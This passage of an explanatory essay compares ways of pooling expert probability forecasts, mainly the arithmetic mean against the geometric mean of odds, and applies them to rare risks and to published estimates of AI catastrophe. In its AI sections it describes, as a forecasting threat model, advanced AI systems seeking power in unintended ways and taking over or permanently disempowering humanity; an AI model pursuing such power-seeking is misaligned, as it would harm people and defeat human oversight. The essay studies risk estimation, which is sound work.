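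Incentives also affect how seriously to take a very small probability. Under the log score, a forecaster who moves from 0.1% to 1 in 10 trillion gains 0.001 if the event doesn't happen and loses 23 if it does. The move improves the expected score only if the true chance is below about 1 in 23,000, so forecasters who expect to be scored have reason to be careful. In a survey that nobody will ever score, they face no penalty for adding ten zeros.

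Sempere also suggested avoiding the problem by having someone interview the specialists, giving the transcripts to good forecasters and pooling the forecasters' probabilities. Ord agreed that a group of Metaculus forecasters might come close to the calibrated experts Sempere had in mind, but considered this a special case. The two positions are compatible, because there is a good case for the geometric mean when people with a record of calibration give considered judgements, since their very low estimates are informative, but not when the numbers come from separate scientific models.

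### Risks that repeat every year

Ord also gave an example in which neither average works. Two experts put the yearly chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and someone has to make a decision whose value is proportional to how long the institution lasts. If the yearly risk stays constant, the expected lifespan is 1 divided by that risk. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, gives about 20 years. The geometric mean of odds, 1.04%, gives 96 years, which Ord thought was better. Ord thought it better still to calculate each expert's expected lifespan first, 10 and 1,000 years, and then average them to get 505 years. The harmonic mean of the two estimates, a constant yearly risk of 0.198%, gives the same lifespan.

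Mennen and another reader pointed out that each year of survival is evidence for the lower estimate, so the pooled yearly risk falls from its initial 5.05% and shouldn't be treated as constant. This was their explanation for why the right average seems to depend on the question. The first row below calculates the result under each estimate separately, then averages the two results. The other rows assume a constant yearly risk.

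| Chance of surviving at least | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert is right, equal chances | 95% | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 5.05% a year (arithmetic mean) | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1.04% a year (geometric mean of odds) | 99% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.198% a year (harmonic mean) | 99.8% | 98% | 82% | 37% |

No constant rate reproduces the first row. The arithmetic mean is correct for the first year, the harmonic mean gives the correct average lifespan, and both are far off in between. It is therefore better to convert each expert's yearly probability into a probability for the whole period of interest before pooling. The experts' probabilities of failure within a century are 99.997% and 9.5%, and their arithmetic mean is 55%, which matches the table.

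The geometric mean of odds also gives different answers for different periods. Pooling the yearly risks and extending the result to a century gives a 65% chance of failure, while pooling the two century-long probabilities gives 98%. Sevilla acknowledged that neither average is consistent when the period changes. Letting the weights change with survival removes the inconsistency for the arithmetic mean, but there is no similar fix for the geometric mean of odds. The inconsistency matters for risks such as nuclear war, which some sources state per year and others per century.

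### How many questions would settle it?

Past questions provide little evidence about which average does better for rare events, because few of them were about such events. According to AI Impacts, the organisers of the tournament that Good Judgment won chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The Metaculus histograms stopped at 1%. In a reply to critics led by the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that the research programme as a whole aimed to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly, and never set out to estimate the chances of extreme events. They accept that it is unclear how much superforecasting improves judgements of rare events with a large impact.

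Even a tournament made up of rare events would need a lot of questions. Suppose one pooling rule gives each event its true probability $q$, and the other gives a higher probability $r$. When a question resolves, the evidence shifts towards whichever rule gave the outcome more probability. On a logarithmic scale, the average shift per question in favour of the correct rule is

$$D = q \ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r},$$

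which is also the difference between the two rules' expected log scores. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total shift of $\ln 20$, or about 3, so it takes about $3/D$ independent questions.

| True probability | Other rule's forecast | Questions needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 120 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,250 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 12,500 | 1.2 |

The number of questions needed rises tenfold each time the risk falls tenfold. With two forecasters, the averages differ by a factor of five only if one estimate is a hundred times the other, so the forecasters would also have to disagree extremely on each question. Even if all 847 Metaculus questions had met that condition, they would not have been enough for the second row.

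The table gives the evidence that a researcher would get on average, and luck can change it a great deal. With 120 questions and a true probability of 1%, the possibilities are:

| Events among the 120 | Chance of this | Evidence for 1% over 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 141 to 1 |
| One | 36% | 27 to 1 |
| Two | 22% | 5 to 1 |
| Three | 9% | About even |
| Four or more | 3% | Favours 5% |

About a third of such tests would therefore fall well short of 20 to 1. Related questions would make this worse, because one war or epidemic can settle many of them at once.

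A bias in the forecasts could also mislead a test. In *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), events that Metaculus forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time if they had a fixed date, but only 17.1% of the time if they could happen at any time before a deadline. Questions about catastrophes are nearly always of the second kind. If forecasts of rare events are also too high, the geometric mean of odds would score better simply because it is lower. The study covers forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it doesn't show whether the bias continues below 1%.

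Another way to test the averages is to wait for long-range forecasts to resolve. *Long range subjective probability* (2023) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving events with low base rates, over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not on which borders would change. A similar study of the two averages would be useful, but it would take decades, and nobody could score forecasts of human extinction if it happened.

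### How reliably do people state tiny probabilities?

Both averages take the reported numbers at face value. For tiny probabilities, those numbers can depend heavily on how someone asks the question.

The clearest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity's survival and also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

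The second survey changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which caused the fall. Readers of the results suggested separating the two by giving one group the same rare examples as percentages, and asking another for "1 in X" after showing them only common events such as coin tosses. The institute ran a different follow-up, which its research director, Ezra Karger, described to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger could not tell whether these people were badly calibrated or meant only that the risk was very low.

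Readers can't infer a specific probability from how someone describes a risk either. Karger mentioned an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, wanted to be optimistic about the chance that AI would cause human extinction and put it at about 15%.

Suppose one member of a panel answers 5% and another, asked in a different format, answers 1 in 15 million. The arithmetic mean is 2.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 17,000. If the same person could have given either answer, the gap between them comes from the question format rather than from different evidence. Neither average then deserves much trust, because the arithmetic mean mostly reflects the percentage answer and the geometric mean is a compromise between two formats.

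An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who had mostly thought about these risks before, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the institute had not tested either group when Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024. Even a thousandth of the effect in the public survey would change an estimate several hundredfold.

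Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people usually ignore very unlikely events, as if the chance were zero, but tend to overweight them when asked to think about them. A survey about catastrophes asks people to think about such events, which suggests that its answers will often be too high. A reader of the post also expected the answers to be too high, because few people ever think about chances as small as 1 in 100 million, and many would use 1 in 100,000 for anything extremely unlikely. Such errors raise both averages, so they don't by themselves favour either one, but the arithmetic mean depends more on the highest answers.

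Researchers can test this skill without waiting for a catastrophe. Morris lists several plans, including checks that people's answers don't contradict each other, forecasts about simulated worlds where the true probability is known, and questions about whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. Karger suggested asking about deaths from bee stings, lightning or falling fridges, since official statistics give the answers. In an early experiment led by Pavel Atanasov with a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others.

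Such data would also allow a direct comparison of the two averages at low probabilities. If people's errors are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean of odds should come closer to the official rates. The result would still not fully apply to unprecedented risks. People's guesses about bee stings are all noisy estimates of one stable rate, whereas experts on a new technology may disagree because they have different theories of how it works.

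### Zeros, trimming and clipping

Anyone who uses the geometric mean of odds has to decide how to handle forecasts of exactly zero. In the institute's 2022 tournament, 10 of the 161 forecasts of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 were exactly zero, and eight of them came from superforecasters. The other 151 forecasts, converted to yearly risks, have a geometric mean of about 1 in 107,000. Replacing each zero with 1 in a billion a year lowers the mean to 1 in 188,000, and using 1 in a quadrillion instead lowers it to 1 in 444,000. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 4,800 without the zeros and 1 in 5,100 with them.

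The usual remedies work differently on the two averages. Suppose ten forecasters give 10%, 3%, 1%, 1%, 0.3%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and 0:

| Treatment | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55% | 0 |
| Leave out the zero | 1.72% | 0.17% |
| Raise low forecasts to 1 in 10,000 | 1.55% | 0.20% |
| Raise low forecasts to 1 in a million | 1.55% | 0.08% |
| Raise low forecasts to 1 in a billion | 1.55% | 0.04% |
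| Drop the highest and the lowest | 0.69% | 0.10% |

Leaving out the zeros assumes that the people who gave them are no different from the rest of the panel, although they presumably consider the risk very low. Clipping, which raises every forecast below some limit to that limit, keeps these people in the panel but assumes that nobody can know a risk is smaller than the limit. The argument about flawed calculations supports having such a limit but doesn't determine where to set it, and in the table the choice changes the geometric mean fivefold.

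Trimming, which drops some of the highest and lowest forecasts, matters more for the arithmetic mean than for the geometric mean. In a large panel with lognormally distributed estimates and a spread of one order of magnitude, the top 5% of estimates supply about three quarters of the arithmetic mean. Dropping the top and bottom 5% reduces that mean from 14 times the median to 4 times. Trimming assumes that extreme forecasts are mistakes and not information. It would fix the arithmetic mean in the lottery case, but in the virus case it would drop the forecast of the only person who had looked up the answer.

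The median of the ten forecasts is 0.2%, and it stays there under every treatment in the table except leaving out the zero, which moves it to 0.3%. The median suits a panel in which most people are roughly right and a few are far off in either direction. But it doesn't reflect how high or low the other forecasts are. If the four highest forecasts all rose to 50%, the median would still be 0.2%.

Sevilla later advised excluding badly calibrated outliers from a panel and taking the geometric mean of odds, or using the median if excluding them isn't possible. But Sevilla chose the arithmetic mean when a reader asked how to pool estimates of extinction risk that spanned many orders of magnitude. The estimates came from fitting different probability curves to the same data. Most of the uncertainty came from the possibility that extreme disasters are much more common than the lower estimates imply,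 and ruling that out was the priority. The reader still preferred the median. Sevilla would have reported both, to show how much uncertainty the data left.

Ord would go further and keep all the estimates, because any single average discards information that some decisions need. Suppose that in Zhang's example, closing the organisation would cost $1 million and a $50,000 precaution would remove the risk. At 3.4%, the expected loss is about $34,000, so the precaution isn't worth buying. But if the source that gave 10% is right, the expected loss is $100,000 and the precaution saves a net $50,000. With a one in three chance of that, it is worth paying up to about $17,000 to find out which source is right. If all three sources had given 3.4%, the inquiry would be worth nothing. Sevilla agreed that the spread matters when more information is available, and recommended publishing the number of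 forecasters and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their forecasts alongside any pooled figure.

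## How much does the choice change estimates of AI catastrophe?

Estimates of the risk from AI can differ by several orders of magnitude, even among people who have read the same arguments. One prize-winning essay put the risk at 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of odds, while the arithmetic mean of the corresponding probabilities is 9.7%. For twelve people who reviewed one report on the subject, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.3% and the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives 16.8%.

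### Froolow's simulation

The essay is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which the health economist Alex Bates wrote in 2022 under the name Froolow. It builds on Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which breaks one kind of disaster into six steps:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand their situation.
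2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage.
5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
6. This is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied:

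$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

Froolow instead asked how likely AI is to escape human control and cause a catastrophe, at any date, if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI). Froolow therefore dropped Carlsmith's first step and added one to exclude catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose. A survey about the steps was answered by 42 readers of three websites where AI risk is a common topic (Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum), 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow changed answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99% to avoid infinite log odds.

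The simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six numbers. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times, following a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. Low products are common because a single low answer makes the product low, however high the other five are. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%.

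The arithmetic mean of the products was 9.7% and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. The arithmetic mean didn't need a simulation. When the answers are drawn independently, the average product is simply the product of the six average answers, and Froolow got 9.7% that way too. With the geometric mean of odds, it matters a great deal whether one pools before or after multiplying:

| What goes into the average | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
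|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, with the six averages then multiplied | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| The 5,000 simulated products | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| The product of each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Each respondent's direct answer about the whole risk | Not given | 23.2% |

In the first row, the geometric mean of odds gives the higher risk because most people answered well above 50% on most steps, and averaging log odds raises the result in that range. The products are mostly small, so in the next two rows the geometric mean of odds is six or seven times lower than the arithmetic mean.

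Froolow took the similarity between 18.7% and 23.2% as a sign that people's answers were consistent. But multiplying each person's own answers before pooling gives 2.3%, a tenth of what the same group said when asked about the whole risk directly. This gap between the step-by-step and direct estimates is larger than the gap between the two averages in any row. One reader of the essay suggested that the products might be too low because people hesitate to give probabilities near 100% and forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened, so every extra step lowers the result. The direct answers could equally be too high, and the survey can't show which is the case.

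### A coin of unknown bias

The sharpest criticism came from an employee of the FTX Foundation, whose Future Fund had announced the contest Froolow was entering. Froolow described the simulated products as the levels of risk in worlds we might be living in. If they are, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean, as in the mixture argument.

The employee's example uses two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. You win if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If the two cases are equally likely, your overall chance is 25%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Suppose someone offers you $80 if you win and charges you $20 if you lose. This bet is worth taking if your chance of winning is above 20%. At 25%, you would gain $5 on average, but someone who trusted the 9% would turn the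 bet down.

Froolow's own results show the same problem. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the total risk, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

Linch Zhang argued that the geometric mean of odds was a reasonable default here because Froolow had pooled a survey of opinions, not objective probabilities for different worlds. Zhang still thought Froolow was far too confident in this choice. The foundation's employee agreed that the geometric mean of odds may be right for combining people's opinions about a single step, but thought any remaining uncertainty should be averaged with the arithmetic mean before anyone acts on the estimate.

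Most of the 5,000 products combine different people's answers, which the simulation treats as independent, so they aren't forecasts that anybody made. This weakens Zhang's defence. Another reader illustrated the problem with two people, one who gives every step a 10% probability and one who gives every step 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%.

| | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
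|---|---|---|
| The two people's own totals | 47% | 0.4% |
| Totals after mixing their answers at random | 2.6% | 0.1% |

Mixing the answers assumes that each person is probably right about some steps and wrong about others, and it almost rules out one person being right about every step. But someone who is optimistic about one step may be optimistic about the rest for the same reason. Froolow found some correlation of this kind in the survey, mostly involving the step about how hard it is to build safe systems. Mixing the survey answers lowered the arithmetic mean from 17.3% to 9.7% and the geometric mean of odds from 2.3% to 1.6%.

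A few very low answers also had a large effect. When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question and reran the simulation, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

### Froolow's reply and the contest

Froolow replied that either average was defensible, expressed a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and called the argument largely beside the point. The essay's main claim is that any single figure leaves out the spread of possible risks, and that a funder should plan differently for a low-risk world and a high-risk one.

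Froolow compared this to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that one electrician in the area did terrible work. If that electrician wired your house, the risk is 50% a year, and otherwise it is about 1%. Expensive insurance might suit a 10% risk, but now your best option is to find out who did the wiring, and then either sell or rewire the house, or stop worrying. The comparison is a good argument for spending more on research into which kind of world we are in. But until you know who wired the house, an insurer still has to set a price, which should depend on the arithmetic mean.

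The choice of average mattered a lot for the Future Fund's contest. The fund's own estimate was 15%, and it regarded figures outside 7% to 35% as major changes of view. A risk of 1.6% was far below that range, while 9.7% was within it.

The essay later won one of two third prizes, worth $25,000 each, in a separate contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The contest received 135 submissions. The judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries, and the announcement includes no verdict on the choice of average. When someone asked how much the winners had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that they hadn't moved the judges a great deal.

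In the discussion below Schukraft's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant and thought the headline should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders, another entrant, at first suspected a sleight of hand that produced a lower number without new information. After rereading the essay, Sanders accepted that averaging odds made more sense for combining survey answers, and came to think the assumption of independence was the greater error.

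Jaime Sevilla agreed about independence and defended the geometric mean of odds, but would have calculated each respondent's total risk first and then pooled the totals. A single answer of 0% would make the pooled risk zero, but Sevilla said the pooler can ignore anyone who gives 0% because they aren't taking the question seriously. Sevilla also suggested limiting the influence of other extreme answers by moving those below the 5th percentile up to it and those above the 95th down to it.

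Sevilla's procedure avoids the simulation's mistake, but its result for Froolow's survey depends on which figure is used as each person's total. It gives 2.3% if the total is the product of their probabilities for the six steps and 23.2% if it is their direct answer. The arithmetic mean of the products is 17.3%.

### Twelve reviews of one report

Carlsmith's report makes a better test because the reviewers all considered the same event and gave an overall probability for it. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a range of people to review the report and published twelve of the reviews, along with each reviewer's probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

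| Reviewer | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | above 77% | 1.21 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | 0.62 |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | −0.85 |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | −1.99 |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | −2.31 |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | −3.32 |
| David Wallace | 2% | −3.89 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | −3.89 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | −5.29 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | −5.52 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | below 0.001% | −11.51 |
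| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | −15.42 |

No reviewer gave a probability of 0%. Two gave only a limit, and the calculations below use 77% and 0.001% for their estimates.

The twelve probabilities add up to 201.4%, so their arithmetic mean is 16.8%. The log odds add up to −52.18 before rounding and average −4.35. The geometric mean of odds is therefore $e^{-4.35} = 0.0129$, or a probability of 1.3%. From highest to lowest, the sixth and seventh estimates are 3.5% and 2%, so the median is 2.75%. The arithmetic mean is 13 times the geometric mean of odds and six times the median.

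| Panel | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve reviewers | 16.8% | 1.3% | 2.75% |
| Without the lowest (Thorstad) | 18.3% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Without the highest (Soares) | 11.3% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Without either of them | 12.4% | 2.2% | 2.75% |
| Without the two lowest | 20.1% | 7.4% | 6.25% |

Each average depends heavily on a different pair of people. Soares and Kokotajlo account for 71% of the sum behind the arithmetic mean, while Thorstad and the anonymous computer scientist account for just over half of the sum of the log odds behind the geometric mean. Leaving out Thorstad and the computer scientist raises the geometric mean of odds almost sixfold, from 1.3% to 7.4%, but the arithmetic mean only from 16.8% to 20.1%.

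This makes it important to know what the two lowest estimates mean. Thorstad's estimate of about 1 in 5 million comes mainly from two steps, a 0.1% probability that safe systems are much harder to build and a 0.5% probability that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment. The anonymous scientist may have misunderstood one of the steps, according to the summary of their review, and gave only an upper limit. If the actual figure was 1 in 10 million, the geometric mean of odds for the whole panel would fall to 0.9%, and the arithmetic mean wouldn't change. Soares's figure could be higher than the 77% used here. At 95%, the arithmetic mean would be 18.3% and the geometric mean of odds 1.5%.

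Judging by their comments, the reviewers disagreed more about how the world works than about the size of a known rate. Soares expected institutions to respond incompetently even to clear warnings, whereas Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily. Thorstad doubted that the systems would tend to seek power at all. If one of these views is broadly right and the others broadly wrong, the mixture argument applies and the arithmetic mean is the better summary. But that mean requires a weight for each view, and the mix of views among twelve invited reviewers is a poor guide to those weights. Adding two more people who agree with Garfinkel would lower the arithmetic mean from 16.8% to 14.4%, even if they offered no new argument.

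The reviews also show the effect of breaking a risk into steps. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, and he warned that multiplying many steps can understate a risk. In 2023, 21 superforecasters reviewed the same report for the company Good Judgment. Their median answers to the six steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their median for the whole risk was 1%, about five times as high. Medians of separate questions don't have to multiply to the median of the total, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's answers were inconsistent. But a reader could take either 0.2% or 1% from the same survey.

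### Surveys of researchers

Larger surveys usually publish a mean or a median but not a geometric mean of odds. The mean is often much higher than the median. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. The question set no deadline. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

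*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the same survey's question about extinction within 100 years, so a quoted "average" from this survey can be 5%, 14.4% or 16.2%. A mean and a median aren't enough to calculate the geometric mean of odds, because it depends on how far below 5% the lower half of the answers falls.

Two other groups have answered almost the same question. One was the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean was 50.5% and their median was in the 40% to 60% band. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers, so it isn't surprising that they were more worried. The tenfold difference between their median and the researchers' is larger than the difference between the researchers' own mean and median.

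The other group consisted of language models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 models from 33 developers, each run five times. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. If the estimates are roughly lognormal, their arithmetic mean is only about 1.1 times their geometric mean, so the choice hardly matters for them. This close agreement doesn't make 10% more trustworthy than the researchers' figures. The models' training data overlap, so 241 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent ones.

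People who work on the problem may also agree more closely than a mixed group. In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk and received 44 answers, the lowest of which was 1.9%. For both of the survey's questions, the median, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds all fell between 20% and 40%, so the choice of average could change the result by a factor of two at most. But people rarely take such a job if they think the risk is one in a million, so the survey had few very low answers to widen the disagreement.

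The geometric mean of odds isn't always lower than the arithmetic mean of probabilities for groups like these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the published estimates of eleven well-known people, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. They defined disaster differently, so their average isn't a usable estimate, but it shows how the two extremes affect each method. If we take the midpoint of each range and treat limits such as "below 0.01%" as exact values, the arithmetic mean is 41% and the geometric mean of odds is 36%. The two are close because Yampolskiy's estimate offsets most of the effect of LeCun's. Without LeCun, the arithmetic mean is 45% and the geometric mean of odds is 57%. Without Yampolskiy, they are 35% and 21%.

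### Panels of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels use more exact definitions. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, "extinction" meant that AI had reduced the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant that it had killed more than 10% of people within five years. The institute reports medians, as do most forecasting groups.

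| Group and date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |

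The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of its regular panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The definition of catastrophe is nearly the same as in the tournament, but the tournament's forecasters were not asked to assume either scenario. The fall from 12% to 10% or 2% therefore doesn't show that experts became less worried.

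The choice of event can matter as much as the choice of average. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median probability for catastrophe more than five times their median for extinction. Their estimate of extinction also more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. By contrast, if we treat the two groups' medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, as two forecasts, their arithmetic mean is 1.7% and their geometric mean of odds is 1.1%.

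Forecasters gave a much higher probability to a much milder event. On the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. A headline that combined these forecasts with the figures in the table under the name "AI catastrophe" would mislead readers far more than a poor choice of average.

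Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites, seems to be the only well-known group that publishes AI risk figures pooled by the geometric mean of odds. In 2022, eleven of its members estimated the probability that AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine, which was 25%. The same method gave 38% for any existential catastrophe from AI, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070.

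These figures are high even though they come from the rule that usually gives lower ones. Samotsvety's forecasters mostly thought the risk was substantial, so there were no estimates of one in a million to pull the average down. The group also published a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, before joining Samotsvety. Their figure for a takeover by 2100 was 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group. Applying Samotsvety's method to the estimates of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers gives 2.2%, though for a narrower event with an earlier deadline.

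### The case against a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that analysts shouldn't rely on a single probability for AI catastrophe. Probability works well for randomness, such as which face of a die will come up, but most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance, which is more like not knowing what is printed on the faces.

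Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three hidden faces. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. Only one face is known to have a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four faces could have one, so the "Plausibility" of rolling a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden faces are like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. These three numbers measure different things, and a forecaster who gives a single probability reports only one of them.

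For AI risk, Lohn would have each expert divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Belief is then $C$, Plausibility is $C + I$, and the probability is $C/(C+N)$. Lohn applies this to an earlier study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts put it at 25%. The arithmetic mean of those two figures is 12.6% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. Yet the two groups could, in principle, agree completely about the evidence for a catastrophe:

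| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned experts | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the groups differ only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn made up the figures to show that this is possible, and suspects that the real groups also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. The study's participants were not asked the questions that would settle this.

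Someone who uses Lohn's method still has to choose a pooling rule. Suppose two experts give 15% and 20% and claim no ignorance. If their evidence is independent, one standard method combines their estimates into 4.2%, which is the same result as multiplying their odds. Another method assigns the conflict between them to ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts have judged the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which implies a probability of about 17%. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be no better at stating Belief and Plausibility than at stating probabilities.

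The wide gap between Belief and Plausibility can also give a decision-maker little guidance. A government that hears "at least 0.05% and at most 99.85%" doesn't know whether to spend a million dollars on prevention or a trillion. Lohn accepts that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities, and proposes that they also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

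Asking Carlsmith's reviewers those questions could have shown whether Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million is based on strong evidence that AI systems won't seek power, or mostly on the absence of a convincing argument that they will.
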